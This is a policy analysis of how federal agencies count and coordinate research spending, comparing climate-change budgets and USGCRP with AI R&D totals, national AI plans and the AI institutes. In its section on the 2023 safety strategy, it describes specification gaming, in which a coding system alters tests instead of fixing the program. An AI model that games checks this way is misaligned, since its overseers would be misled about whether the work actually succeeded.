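Thirteen years earlier, GAO's *Climate Change* (2005) examined how OMB's totals changed over time. OMB reported that climate funding rose from $2.35 billion in 1993 to $5.09 billion in 2004, an increase of 55 percent after inflation. GAO could not determine whether funding had grown that much, because OMB had kept changing what it counted.

The largest jump came in 2003, when technology funding rose by $918 million. GAO traced about 47 percent of the rise to accounts that OMB had not listed before. These included $152 million at NASA, partly for reducing aircraft emissions, and $40 million at NIST for work that included climate measurement instruments. OMB didn't explain whether these were new programs or old ones it was counting for the first time.

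Most of the rest came from two Department of Energy accounts that OMB had already listed. The nuclear energy account went from $32 million to $257 million, and the account covering fusion, hydrogen and greenhouse gas capture went from $35 million to $298 million. OMB had widened its definitions to include more nuclear and fusion research. It told GAO that the previous administration had not considered nuclear programs part of its climate work, but the new one did.

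The newly listed accounts and these two make up nearly all of the $918 million. GAO couldn't separate larger budgets from broader definitions, so some of the increase may have been new money. But the increase isn't evidence that the government had decided to do more about climate change that year.

OMB also stopped distinguishing between programs that were mainly about climate change and those only indirectly related to it. For 2001, it had reported $810 million for energy conservation and shown that $191 million of that went to indirectly related programs, such as grants to insulate the homes of poor families. By 2003, it reported the whole account as a single figure. Another new entry was $2 million for the Andean Counterdrug Initiative, which OMB included on the grounds that less coca growing in Peru would allow the land to store more carbon.

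The science figures were more stable. OMB and the body that then coordinated USGCRP each reported science funding, and from 1998 to 2004 their totals were identical or less than 1 percent apart. The breakdown by topic was much less consistent. The coordinating body presented detailed science funding in seven different ways between 1993 and 2004, and GAO concluded that nobody could construct a consistent trend for the whole period. The figures could therefore show roughly whether total science funding had grown, but not how the money had moved between topics.

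OMB officials replied that they had little time. In recent years Congress had wanted each report within 45 days of the President's budget, so they had to rely on figures that agencies could produce quickly. They added that Congress had requested each report separately and had never required a consistent format, and that the figures were consistent within the three years each report covered. This is a reasonable defense of the staff, but it also means that anyone who builds a ten-year trend from several reports is using them in a way OMB did not design them for.

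GAO recommended that OMB keep the same format where it could, explain any changes, and publish a *crosswalk*, a table showing the same spending under the old and new methods. OMB agreed to the recommendations about content and format. It had tried a crosswalk in 2004, but that table did not show whether the additional money came from new programs or from existing ones that OMB had just begun to count.

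### Two AI totals for the same year

The November 2024 supplement lists core AI spending for fiscal year 2024 as $1,789.0 million. The May 2026 supplement lists $2,237.0 million for the same year, which is $448.0 million, or 25 percent, higher.

At first sight, two items in the later table seem to explain the difference. The table includes $359.4 million for the military services and defense offices other than DARPA. Its AI column also includes $78.3 million in *supplemental funds*, which Congress provides on top of regular appropriations. NITRD describes its AI figures as covering "nondefense" research. If the earlier total left out both amounts, they would account for $437.7 million, nearly the whole difference.

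But the earlier total also included military funding, so "nondefense" is the wrong description. Its table lists $263.4 million for the same defense offices and another $346.6 million for DARPA. The defense offices therefore account for $96.0 million of the increase and supplemental funds for $78.3 million, which together make up 39 percent of it.

| Core AI spending for fiscal year 2024, in millions of dollars | November 2024 supplement | May 2026 supplement | Change |
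|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy, except nuclear security | 157.7 | 291.6 | +133.9 |
| NSF, regular funds | 400.1 | 519.2 | +119.1 |
| Military services and other defense offices | 263.4 | 359.4 | +96.0 |
| Supplemental funds (Food and Drug Administration and NSF) | not in total | 78.3 | +78.3 |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | 10.0 | 47.0 | +37.0 |
| National Nuclear Security Administration | 28.0 | 60.0 | +32.0 |
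| DARPA | 346.6 | 322.3 | −24.3 |
| ARPA-H, a health research agency | 50.6 | 27.2 | −23.4 |
| All others | 532.6 | 532.0 | −0.6 |
| **Total** | **1,789.0** | **2,237.0** | **+448.0** |

Some of the supplemental money seems to have moved to a later year. The earlier supplement lists $47.5 million for the Food and Drug Administration under 2023, and the later one lists the same amount under 2024. Another $4.9 million for the agency moved from 2024 to 2025. An analyst who took the 2023 figures from the earlier supplement and the 2024 figures from the later one would count the $47.5 million twice.

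The largest changes, at the Department of Energy and NSF, may be partly real. The earlier figures used enacted appropriations, while the later ones reflect final budget authority. The National Science and Technology Council notes that final spending in priority fields tends to exceed the amounts first proposed, because agencies receive and fund more proposals in those fields. This explanation is plausible for NSF, whose program officers choose many grants after Congress passes the budget. If they chose more AI projects than NSF had expected, research did move toward AI.

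Other changes look more like recounting. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported $11 million for AI in 2023 and $10 million for 2024, but the 2024 figure was later revised to $47 million. The supplement gives no reason for the revision.

The Department of Energy's supercomputing figures are the clearest case. For 2024, the earlier table lists $525.6 million for research on advanced computing systems and $417.9 million for computing infrastructure and applications. The later table lists $167.1 million and $754.7 million for the same headings. The combined total fell only slightly, from $943.5 million to $921.8 million, so officials most likely moved about $350 million from one heading to the other. The later table therefore shows much less computing research in 2024, although the work in the department's laboratories probably changed little.

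These revisions are large enough to turn a reported decrease into an increase. According to the earlier supplement, regular core AI funding fell by 7 percent, from $1,914.2 million in 2023 to $1,789.0 million in 2024. With the later figure for 2024, again without supplemental funds, it rose by 13 percent. Someone could therefore cite an official table to argue either that the government was neglecting AI research or the opposite.

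### When a percentage replaces a count

The AI crosscut, the money for AI inside other categories, is even less certain. The 2024 figure rose from $1,188.5 million in the earlier supplement to $1,674.3 million in the later one. The reported total for AI spending that year, core and crosscut together, rose from just under $3.0 billion to $3.9 billion.

NIH's entries suggest how this can happen. In the earlier supplement, AI makes up 30.5 percent of NIH's spending on large-scale data analysis in 2023, 2024 and the 2025 request. In the later supplement, the share is 40.3 percent in 2024, 2025 and the 2026 request. Real projects would be very unlikely to produce the same share three years in a row in both supplements, so NIH seems to have applied a fixed percentage to the whole category and later replaced it with a higher one.

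Agencies have to estimate this way for future years, because they can't count grants they haven't made yet. The higher percentage may also be more accurate, since medical researchers were increasingly using AI. But the change had a large effect on the figures for 2024, a year that was already over. NIH's AI spending within data analysis rose from $399.7 million to $535.2 million, while the whole category grew by only $17.8 million. At the old percentage, AI spending would have risen by about $5 million, so the new percentage accounts for roughly $130 million of the increase.

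A new $20 million program for alignment research would be less than a twentieth of the revision to core AI spending for 2024. It would show up only in a project-by-project review, like GAO's review of the nanotechnology initiative's safety research. NITRD's coordination office has planned an online inventory of the programs that agencies report, and PCAST supports the idea. To help track alignment funding, the inventory would need to list the amount for each project and keep old entries when the definitions change.

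## What interagency committees, joint programs and national plans change

Budget tables are poor evidence of whether an initiative changes research. Other signs of coordination include jointly funded grants, shared equipment, and plans that assign tasks to particular agencies. PCAST's favorable 2024 assessment of NITRD relied heavily on the agencies' own satisfaction. A stricter test is whether an agency funded something it probably would not have funded alone.

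### What a working group and its staff produce

Federal officials coordinate AI research through an interagency working group that dates from 2018 and covers 32 agencies. NITRD lists the group's output since then as three requests for public comment, two workshops in 2019, six plans and reports, and an online directory of grant programs. The list includes no joint call for research proposals. The latest request for comment, in February 2025, drew more than 10,000 responses and helped the White House prepare its AI Action Plan, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026).

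The directory may be the most useful item for scientists. Users can filter its more than 220 federal programs by agency and topic, so a researcher turned down by one program officer can look for another. Officials may also learn at meetings that another agency is planning a similar call for proposals and change their own. This could save money or fill a gap, but there is little public record of such conversations.

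NITRD's coordination office supplies the staff. In 2023, one of its employees was the working group's technical coordinator, the secretary of a separate AI subcommittee, and one of the 27 people who wrote that year's national plan for AI research. Without these staff, officials with full-time jobs elsewhere would have to do the drafting and scheduling.

The agencies that write the plans are often not the ones with the most money. NIST supplied 10 of the 27 writers but accounted for less than 2 percent of core AI spending in 2024. NSF, with about a quarter of the spending, supplied one writer, and DARPA supplied none. Senior NSF and Department of Energy officials sat on the committees above the writers, but a writing team like this can still agree on a priority without committing much of the money needed to pursue it.

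### What reviewers of the nanotechnology initiative could measure

The nanotechnology initiative has a longer record. It grew out of informal talks in the mid-1990s, when agencies that already funded nanoscale research started discussing a common vision, according to the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006). Reported spending then grew fourfold in a decade. This is some of the best evidence that a group of program managers can influence a budget. But these managers already had programs they could count as nanotechnology, so their success in creating the initiative doesn't show how much research it added.

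Only 13 of the 25 agencies in the National Nanotechnology Initiative had budgets for nanotechnology research in 2006, according to EHS Today's *Nanotechnology Report* (2006). The other 12 could share information but had no nanotechnology grants to redirect.

Congress required an outside review of the nanotechnology initiative every three years. The first, by the National Research Council in 2006, covered the economic impact of nanotechnology, how American research compared with other countries', responsible development, and whether manufacturers could build materials from molecules that assemble themselves. Studying these topics does not show what would have happened without the initiative. Nanotechnology could transform an industry even if federal coordination had contributed very little, and a country could lead in research because it already had more chemists.

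Later reviewers had trouble even defining success. The National Research Council's *Triennial Review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2013) noted that the initiative's vision, of controlling matter at the nanoscale to revolutionize industry and benefit society, gave only a "high-level, generalized" definition. In its interim report, the council's committee warned that analysts could now process far more data than they knew how to interpret, which might produce "exciting graphical representations whose meaning remains uncertain". It advised the initiative to have its scientists build models to test whether the existing measures were valid, and to support research on better indicators.

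That warning applies to counts of papers and patents, the most obvious way to look for an initiative's effect on science. Suppose a chemist has studied tiny catalyst particles for fifteen years. After the initiative begins, she starts calling them "nanoparticles" in her titles and grant applications because program officers are looking for the word. A database would show a new nanotechnology researcher with a growing list of publications, even though her laboratory was running the same experiments as before.

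To rule this out, a study would have to identify research by its materials and methods rather than its vocabulary. It would also need a comparison, such as similar fields outside the initiative or countries without such an initiative. The comparison would be imperfect, since a field may attract an initiative because it is already growing quickly.

The Trump administration adopted "Super Intelligence" as its term for all AI in September 2026, and NSF's web page on AI research, *Super Intelligence*, now describes the agency as a major funder of "SI research". An analyst who searches future grants only for "artificial intelligence" might find a sharp drop caused by the new name rather than a change in research.

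### Safety in the national AI research plans

White House committees published national plans for AI research in 2016, 2019 and 2023, under three presidents. The latest is the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023). It kept eight strategies and some text from the earlier plans, and added a ninth strategy on international cooperation.

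Strategy 4 covers safety and security, including the question of how much testing is enough before deploying a system whose behavior is partly unpredictable and hard to explain. It proposes research on formal verification (mathematically proving that a system stays within certain limits) and on testing large systems that combine many AI and conventional components. It also calls for ways to give researchers access to very large models they can't afford to build.

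The strategy also mentions alignment problems, including existential risk from advanced AI and *specification gaming*, in which a system meets a numerical target without doing the task its designers wanted. For example, a programming system rewarded for passing tests might alter the tests instead of fixing the program. The National Science and Technology Council concluded that such long-term risks are hard to quantify and need more research. In the security section, it also noted the lack of good metrics for "goal alignment".

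The safety strategy has no budget, no responsible agency and no deadline. The plan's proposed measures of progress include total spending on AI research and the numbers of scholarships, multiagency programs and federally supported test facilities. None of these is specific to safety, so all of them could rise without a single new grant for research on specification gaming. Counting multiagency programs also treats coordination as a success, whatever the programs study.

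The plan may still have helped in ways these measures would not detect. For example, a program officer who wanted to fund alignment research could have cited it to a skeptical superior. Evidence of that would have to come from the officer, or from a call for proposals that cited the plan as justification.

The official follow-up offers little such evidence. The National Science and Technology Council's *2020–2024 Progress Report* (2024) contains a table of 21 federal bodies, with an X wherever one made "some level of effort" on a strategy. Eleven have an X for safety and security, and 18 for long-term investment in fundamental and responsible AI research. An X could stand for a $100 million program or a small project by a few employees.

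Some of the report's examples also fit their categories poorly. Under fundamental and responsible research, it describes a Census Bureau project that uses AI to spot new housing in satellite images, which is mainly a use of AI. The report also presents the growth of all federal AI spending since 2018 as a sign of commitment to "safe, trustworthy, transparent, and fair AI". Much of that spending has other aims, so its growth is very weak evidence about safety research.

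The National Science and Technology Council's May 2026 supplement still lists interpretability and controllability among its research interests, but its list of AI priorities has nothing like the 2023 document's passage on existential risk and specification gaming. Neither document assigns funding to these subjects, so the change in wording doesn't show whether any research stopped.

### When a law gives the work to an agency

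The National AI Initiative Act, which became law in January 2021, directed NIST to create a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI systems and NSF to fund research and education, according to the House Science Committee. The act also required NSF to set up a task force to study whether to build a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which would give researchers access to data and computing power.

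These assignments are easier to track than the strategies in the research plans. NIST produced its framework, the task force published a design for the research resource, and NSF launched a pilot of the resource in 2024. By August 2026 the pilot had supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, with resources from 13 federal agencies and 28 private contributors, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026).

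NAIRR is a good example of useful coordination because it gives researchers access to computing power. A university team that wants to examine a large AI model may lack the computing power it needs, and a grant from one small program may not buy enough. But if an agency contributes time on a supercomputer it already owns, other projects may have to wait, and the program then changes who does research more than how much research is done. Access also doesn't guarantee that anyone will use the computing power to study alignment.

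The pilot also lacks a permanent basis in law. A bill to formally establish the resource passed the House Science Committee in 2024, and its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025.

### What the Action Plan assigned

The Trump administration released its AI Action Plan in July 2025. The plan's section on interpretability and control opens with the problem that developers often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer, which makes AI hard to rely on in defense and other work where lives are at stake. The section names agencies for most of the research (*2025 AI Action Plan*, AGORA archive of AI policy documents, 2025).

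| Proposed work | Agencies responsible | Budget | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program on interpretability, control and resistance to attack | DARPA leads, with NSF and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation | None | None |
| An event at which academics test AI systems for weaknesses | Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, NSF and the NIST center | None | None |
| Guidelines to help agencies evaluate AI systems | NIST, including its center | None | None |
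| Research on how to measure and evaluate AI | NIST, Energy, NSF and "other Federal science agencies" | None | None |
| Meetings on how to build evaluations | The NIST center | None | At least twice a year |

This is more specific than the 2023 safety strategy. If the interpretability program never starts, Congress can ask DARPA why. Responsibility for research on measurement is much less clear, because NIST, the Department of Energy, NSF and other unspecified agencies are all supposed to lead it. An agency that does nothing can reasonably expect one of the others to act. In Ting's model, several capable agencies may do worse than one in this situation.

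The plan's military justification could also affect which questions get funded. Research on whether a model's explanation of a targeting decision is accurate fits that justification better than research on whether a chatbot flatters its users, even if both projects use similar methods.

The Wilson Center checked the plan's 103 recommendations against the public record as of August 27, 2026.

| Status | Recommendations |
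|---|---|
| Completed, in the sense that a public administrative product exists | 7 |
| Partly implemented | 54 |
| In progress | 9 |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 |

Agencies had done better on recommendations they could meet by issuing a document than on those that required appropriations or sustained cooperation among agencies, which new research programs usually need. Evaluation had progressed further than many other subjects. The NIST center had published evaluations of two foreign models and, with the British government's AI Security Institute, a preliminary assessment of a third, though the Wilson Center found no public evidence of how other agencies used the results.

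The Action Plan also promised a new national research plan that would prioritize interpretability, control and robustness. NSF had already asked for public comments on such a plan in April 2025. The House committee's paper for a hearing in January 2026 still listed the new plan as a recommendation. The supplement that the National Science and Technology Council issued in May 2026 took its priorities from the Action Plan and mentioned no new research plan. The working group's web page still presents the nine strategies of 2023 as the group's guide.

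### A budget that came before the plan

The May 2026 supplement describes the President's 2026 request for AI research as supporting the priorities of the Action Plan. But the President sent that request to Congress on May 2, 2025, almost three months before the White House released the plan, so the plan can't have determined the amounts requested. Officials may have had the same priorities in mind for both documents, but the supplement's justification came after the request.

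The requested amounts also fit poorly with the plan's goals for interpretability and control. The request would have cut core AI research funding by 25 percent at both DARPA and NSF, two of the three bodies later chosen for the plan's interpretability program. NIST's would have stayed almost level, at about $48 million. A new program would therefore have had to compete for a smaller budget. We can't tell from these figures what would have happened to interpretability itself, because an agency could protect one subject while cutting others.

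White House priorities do seem to have influenced where the proposed cuts fell. At NSF, the request would have reduced core AI research by 25 percent and all the other computing research that NSF reports to NITRD by 70 percent. So being a national priority may protect a subject when an administration wants to shrink an agency. How much it does depends on Congress, which rejected most of the proposed cut to NSF.

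### The AI institutes as a test of shared funding

Coordination moves money most clearly when several agencies fund the same research program, as with the National AI Research Institutes. NSF invites university teams to propose large research centers on chosen themes, and other agencies can help pay for the ones that suit their missions. Two agencies may each contribute $10 million to a $20 million center that neither would fund alone.

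In 2023, NSF announced seven new institutes at a total cost of $140 million, or $20 million each on average. Five other federal agencies and IBM contributed. Their choices followed their missions closely:

| Subject of the institute | Funders named |
|---|---|
| Trustworthy AI in law and society | NSF and NIST |
| AI agents for cybersecurity | NSF, Homeland Security and IBM |
| Climate-smart farming and forestry | Agriculture |
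| Links between AI and the brain | NSF and Defense |
| Educational technology (two institutes) | NSF and Education |
| Decisions in disasters and public health | No partner named |

The Department of Agriculture paid for the farming institute by itself. It might have supported similar research without the joint program. If so, the program mainly brought that work into a national network under a shared name. The program is more likely to have produced research that would not otherwise have been funded where two agencies split the cost, because neither may have been willing to pay for the whole institute. Even then, NSF might have funded the same team alone and spent less on something else.

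NITRD's annual figures show how much the partners contributed across all the institutes.

| Funder, in millions of dollars | 2023 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | 64.4 | 52.3 | −12.1 |
| Agriculture | 40.0 | 8.0 | −32.0 |
| Defense | 7.2 | 3.0 | −4.2 |
| NIST | 4.7 | 1.3 | −3.4 |
| Education | 2.2 | 4.4 | +2.2 |
| **Total** | **118.5** | **69.0** | **−49.5** |

Agencies other than NSF provided $54.1 million in 2023, or 46 percent of the total. This fell to $16.7 million in 2024, or 24 percent. For 2025, they requested $10.4 million out of $72.3 million, or 14 percent. Even the 2023 amount equaled only about 3 percent of core federal spending on AI research.

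Accounting, rather than a retreat from joint funding, could explain much of the fall. The Department of Agriculture's figure fell by $32.0 million, most of the $37.4 million drop in partner money. An institute typically runs for several years, so if the department recorded the full cost of its awards in 2023, its figure would have fallen in 2024 even though the research continued. NITRD gives no reason for the change. Its table also has no column for the Department of Homeland Security, which NSF named as a funder of the cybersecurity institute, so the partners' true share may have been higher.

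The next round is stronger evidence that other agencies were less involved. In 2025, NSF announced $100 million for five institutes and a central hub connecting the network. It named Capital One and Intel as partners, but no other federal agency. Companies can replace some of the lost money, but they don't have the missions of the agencies that dropped out.

NSF presented the 2025 awards as in line with the Action Plan, and the American Institute of Physics (AIP 2025) reported new funding for the institutes as part of NSF's response to the plan. Yet three of the five institutes began in 2020 and were receiving money for a second phase. Choosing among proposals for large centers takes months, so NSF had probably done most of the selection before the White House published the plan.

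How much the partners paid after 2024 is hard to establish. The National AI Initiative Act requires consistent reporting of spending on the institutes, and earlier figures listed that spending by agency. The May 2026 supplement, which serves as the Act's annual report to Congress, replaces the list with a link to NSF's website.

The partnership most relevant to safety research is the institute on trustworthy AI, which studies what makes people trust AI, whether existing technical methods deserve that trust, and which policies would help. NIST had a clear reason to contribute because measurement is its mission and its director said that the ability to measure the trustworthiness of AI systems was limited. One of the 2025 institutes also aims to make AI assistants safer, but NSF named no other federal agency as a funder. A joint program can bring in a second agency when that agency already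 considers the subject part of its work. It is less likely to help with a question outside every agency's mission, because there is no obvious partner.

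## Who can move money between agencies

A coordinator needs some power over agencies' budgets early in the process to get them to fund research that none of them would choose by itself. Once Congress has appropriated money to one agency, officials generally can't transfer it to another unless a law allows it, so most of the bargaining happens while the agencies and OMB are still preparing the President's budget request.

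The US Global Change Research Program (USGCRP) is the most useful case because officials put strong controls on its budget in its first years and later dropped them.

### What gives a coordinator power

Suppose three agencies agree to spend $10 million each on a study of how well safety tests predict an AI system's behavior. OMB then tells one of them to cut its total budget. That agency's managers would rather give up the joint study than one of their own programs. If they withdraw, the other two agencies have $20 million for a $30 million study and may drop it too.

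Coordinators have several ways to prevent this.

| Arrangement | How it helps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Early joint planning | Agencies agree on projects and shares before they draft their budgets | An agency can still back out |
| A single OMB review | Budget staff for all the agencies read the joint program together | It takes a lot of senior officials' time |
| Budget fence | The agency can't use the money for anything else | It protects weak projects along with good ones |
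| Lead agency | One agency is responsible for the result | It can't give orders to the others |
| Reserve fund | The coordinator can pay for work that no agency wants | Congress has to provide the money or let agencies pool it |

The single review matters because OMB divides its work by agency. Each budget examiner on OMB's staff normally handles one agency or part of one. An examiner who sees only that budget may cut a $10 million item without knowing that a $30 million study depends on it. These examiners have a lot of influence. Pasachoff's *The President's Budget as a Source of Agency Policy Control* examines how their offices help the President control what agencies do.

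Only a reserve fund lets the coordinator pay for research on a question that every agency has turned down. A fence can't help because it applies only to money already budgeted, and no agency has budgeted any for that question.

### How officials built the global change budget

The first attempt at coordination relied on a lead agency and failed. In 1987, OSTP's director, William Graham, created a committee to plan global change research and chose Tony Calio, the head of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), to chair it. At the first meeting, according to the case study *This far and no further*, the other agencies' representatives refused to accept Calio's leadership, and OMB told them not to expect new money. Calio soon left both the committee and the government.

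The committee survived and gained more support from the White House. The Global Change Research Act of 1990, reprinted in the National Academies' *Accomplishments of the U.S. Global Change Research Program* (2017), required agencies to send high-ranking officials, if possible the heads of the relevant divisions. The National Research Council's *Advancing the Science of Climate Change* (2010) explains that the directors of OMB and OSTP also began issuing joint "Terms of Reference" each year, several months before work on the President's budget began. These set out the duties of the White House offices, the agencies and the committee.

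The most detailed account of the budget process comes from the Office of Technology Assessment's *Preparing for an Uncertain Climate* (1993), a study by an office that then advised Congress on technology. It describes these steps:

1. Program managers submitted new projects to a subgroup of the committee, which recommended whether to include them.
2. Each agency prepared its own global change budget and consulted the others about joint projects.
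3. The committee negotiated with the agencies and sent OMB one proposal covering all of them.
4. The OMB examiners for every participating agency reviewed the proposal at one meeting, with one examiner in the lead.
5. OMB returned each agency's part along with the rest of that agency's budget.
6. The agency adjusted its whole budget to meet OMB's spending target.

In the program's first few years, an agency could not take back money it had committed to global change research, even if OMB later cut the agency's total. By 1993 this restriction, known as a fence, was gone, and agencies could reject OMB's recommendations and use the money elsewhere.

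The Office of Technology Assessment says the program imposed the fence, while former officials told GAO that OMB refused to let agencies move the money. Both accounts may be right, since the committee could ask for a fence but needed OMB to enforce it.

One of these former officials recalled that each agency had to prove its projects served the program's goals, and that reviewers asked whether the projects were ready to start. People who helped run a system may remember it as stricter than it was. The Office of Technology Assessment found that the committee had criteria for choosing projects but did not apply them systematically.

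All these controls ended when the budget reached Congress. Seven appropriations subcommittees in each chamber had authority over parts of the program, and none was responsible for the whole. NASA, NOAA and NSF shared the cost of several large ocean studies, for example, and each study depended on all three. In one budget cycle, NASA received more than it had requested for these studies, and NOAA and NSF received nothing. NASA covered the gap so the studies could continue. An agency with less money to spare might have had to let them end.

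### How much of the early growth was new money

Reported spending on global change research rose fivefold in 1990, to $664 million. Pennisi reported in *1990 Budget Preserves Healthy Increase For Global Climate Change Research* that this came more from a broader definition than from larger budgets. The committee's plan had called for $191.5 million. NASA then relabeled almost $500 million of its spending as part of the program, which is enough to explain the whole difference.

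The President requested $1.034 billion for 1991, an increase of $375 million. Robert Corell, who ran NSF's geosciences division and was vice chairman of the committee, said that this time the increase was new money, according to Pennisi's *Billion-Dollar Budget For Global Change Means Big Boosts For NASA, NOAA, NSF*. Corell had helped write the plan and had an interest in presenting it well, but he is more believable because he also admitted that agencies had redefined existing work the year before.

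By 1993 the program's budget had reached $1.33 billion, twice the 1990 level. The Office of Technology Assessment judged the budget process "reasonably successful" at winning new funding and getting agencies to cooperate. It also estimated that existing projects made up about 70 percent of the proposed budget when the program started.

This suggests that USGCRP began mostly as a new label and then attracted a good deal of new money. It is harder to tell how much of that money was additional, because NASA alone accounted for $172 million of the increase requested for 1991, and it was planning a large satellite system that it might have built under another name. The fence can't explain all the growth, because concern about climate change was rising at the same time.

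### Satellites got most of the money

NASA's projects accounted for 69 percent of the program's budget in 1993, and the Department of the Interior, which manages much of the country's public land, for 3 percent. The division by subject was just as uneven.

| Subject | 1993 budget | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Climate, water and the chemistry of land, sea and air | $937 million | 71% |
| Ecosystems | $224 million | 17% |
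| Earth's history, geology and the sun | $143 million | 11% |
| Human interactions with the environment | $22 million | 2% |

The Office of Technology Assessment found gaps in research that the price of equipment could not explain. NASA spent two-thirds of the program's money for studying ecosystems, mainly on observing them from space rather than on finding out how climate change would affect them. The agencies that managed land and regulated pollution played only a minor part, in some cases because they were reluctant to join. A large share for NASA would not by itself show that other research was neglected, because satellites are expensive. A $200,000 grant to an ecologist may reveal as much about a forest as an instrument that costs hundreds of times more.

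The satellites also made the whole program vulnerable to changes in one project. NASA's Earth Observing System began as a $30 billion plan and shrank to $8 billion. The instruments NASA dropped included one that might have detected subtle ecological changes that existing satellites could not. Most participants at an Office of Technology Assessment workshop thought NASA would probably have designed a different system if it had planned to spend $8 billion from the start.

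Global change research on human interactions fared worst. A National Research Council committee found "an almost complete mismatch" between the agencies that funded global change research and those with strong social science. The National Science Foundation paid for 42 percent of the work on human interactions, or about $9 million.

Research on how society could adapt to a changing climate was mostly outside the program. Officials set up a separate working group for it, which found only $8.2 million of projects focused on adaptation in 1992. None was at the Department of the Interior, although the department was responsible for 500 million acres. The group had no influence over which projects agencies funded, so it mainly listed what they were already doing. The committee abolished it in 1992.

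Strong budget controls did not correct this imbalance and may have helped preserve it. The committee defined the program's purpose as observing, understanding and predicting global change. A study of how farmers might respond to drought fell outside that purpose, so the fence did not protect it. If officials built an AI safety program mainly around cybersecurity, a fence would protect the cybersecurity projects but not alignment research.

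In *Usable information for policy*, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. (1995) similarly found that the committee had failed to give policymakers the "usable information" Congress had asked for in 1990, and that this was one reason the White House replaced the committee in 1994. He traced the failure to problems in the legislative process, the participants' outlook, and the way the United States had organized science since the Second World War. On this account, more money for the same research would not have solved the problem.

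### What happened without the fence

The joint budget review continued for several years after the fence ended, then lapsed too. A former official told GAO, for a 2011 report, that there had been no such review for 12 years. OMB staff said that a formal review takes so much effort that it works only for a limited number of topics, and that large meetings of senior officials are hard to schedule.

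Total funding didn't collapse when the controls disappeared. GAO reports that federal climate science funding, in 2010 dollars, was $1.85 billion in 1993, peaked at $2.39 billion in 1995, fell to a low of $1.82 billion in 2006 and was $2.12 billion in 2010. Agencies evidently had their own reasons to keep paying for this research. The totals don't show whether agencies stopped paying for the parts that mattered more to the program than to themselves, where losing a budget fence should do the most damage.

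In August and September 2010, GAO sent a questionnaire to 106 federal officials who worked on climate budgets or priorities, and 73 replied. They gave widely varying answers when asked to name the government's climate priorities. Adaptation was the most common answer, but almost as many officials cited items from the plans of separate science and technology programs. Only a few said that the government lacked priorities.

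The official documents didn't help, because an agency could find support for almost any reasonable project in one of them. White House guidance from July 2010 emphasized a national climate assessment and monitoring greenhouse gas emissions. USGCRP's plan, written in 2003 and revised in 2008, concentrated on reducing scientific uncertainty, and the climate technology plan included capturing carbon dioxide.

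Officials could agree on a priority but could not make agencies fund it. A senior official at the US Global Change Research Program told GAO that the program "does not control any resources" and that its work did not amount to setting priorities. Another official said that agencies would have to end existing programs to make room for new ones, and that they strongly resisted doing so.

The officials surveyed were not a representative sample, and some answered only part of the questionnaire. OSTP sent a single collective reply and argued that answers from individual officials deserved less weight when their managers had not checked them. The unchecked answers are probably more useful here, since a manager would be likely to repeat the official priorities.

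### Proposals for a reserve fund

A 2009 National Research Council report, which GAO cites, found that USGCRP's lack of central budget authority limited its ability to start research outside or across agency missions. The council proposed giving the program's director a larger discretionary budget, which could pay for workshops and provide seed money for work that mattered more to the program than to any one agency.

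Experts at a 2008 meeting on the program wanted both a flexible pool of money for agencies that took part and a penalty for those that ignored shared priorities. They also favored OMB's earlier practice of ranking shared priorities above those of individual agencies when it reviewed climate science budgets.

Member agencies already paid for USGCRP's coordination office, contributing 0.35 percent of their reported climate research funding in 2010. On $2.1 billion, that comes to about $7 million, enough for an office but not for a research program. Raising the rate to 2 percent would bring in about $42 million, but it would also give agencies a stronger reason to report less climate research, a problem some officials had noticed even at the lower rate.

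Some officials thought central control of the money was impractical because many climate projects also serve other purposes. A satellite that measures ocean temperatures also helps forecast hurricanes, and a climate director might cut it without considering the forecasts. A former OSTP director testified that central budgeting for such a program was "incompatible with the Federal budget structures and processes".

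These objections apply much more to a takeover of agency budgets than to a small reserve. A $20 million fund for questions that no agency will pay for would not affect the hurricane satellite. Congress would still have to decide which appropriations bill should include the fund and which agency should award the grants.

GAO made a more modest recommendation that the White House set clear priorities and define each agency's role, but later closed it as not implemented. The government had produced several new climate plans by 2015, but GAO found it unclear how they related to one another, and the plans generally did not cover how the government would pay for the work.

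### What the program achieved

The National Research Council wrote in 2010 that USGCRP had made "enormous contributions" to the understanding of climate change over two decades. It also credited the program with supporting the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science. The council was not completely independent of the program, because the 1990 act gives it a role in recommending the program's priorities. Most of the research came from agencies that would have done some of it without the program.

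The evidence for better coordination is somewhat stronger. In its 2018 review of climate programs, GAO found that managers at different agencies worked together through USGCRP to avoid the harmful effects of fragmentation. This is compatible with the 2011 survey. Managers who disagree about national priorities can still use meetings to avoid duplicating each other's work, because doing so saves each of them money, whereas filling a gap requires one of them to spend it.

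### How the White House dismantled the coordinating office

On April 8, 2025, the Trump administration removed the federal employees at USGCRP from their positions. Waldman (2025), in *Why Trump axed the Global Change Research Program*, reported that the administration also ended a contract with ICF International, a consulting firm that supported the National Climate Assessment, the program's main report on how climate change affects the country. In a chapter of Project 2025, a conservative plan for the administration, OMB director Russell Vought had proposed dismantling federal climate programs.

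The administration could close the office without a new law from Congress, but the 1990 act remained in force and requires an assessment every four years. The White House announced in July 2026 that the program would return, but it is unclear how much of its former work will resume, because the act doesn't guarantee that experienced staff will be available to write the assessment.

Pielke blames some of the program's trouble on its structure. In an essay published by the American Enterprise Institute, he describes USGCRP as a "roll-up of agency programs". In a separate essay, he argues that putting the national assessment inside the White House made it a tempting target for political interference. He also criticizes the assessment's scientific content and thinks its participants used science to promote the policies they preferred.

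His point about location applies to other initiatives. A coordinating office needs to be close to OMB and the President to influence budgets, but that also makes it easier for a new President to shut it down. Separate appropriations weakened USGCRP, but they also protected its member agencies' research from the closure.

That protection is limited because OMB can also act against individual research centers. AIP reported on a draft internal memo showing that, as early as November 2025, Vought had approved a plan to break up the National Center for Atmospheric Research, which NSF supports. The public learned of the plan only in mid-December. OMB staff discussed "taking action against" climate research at two of the center's laboratories. In June 2026 a judge temporarily blocked the transfer of one major part of the center.

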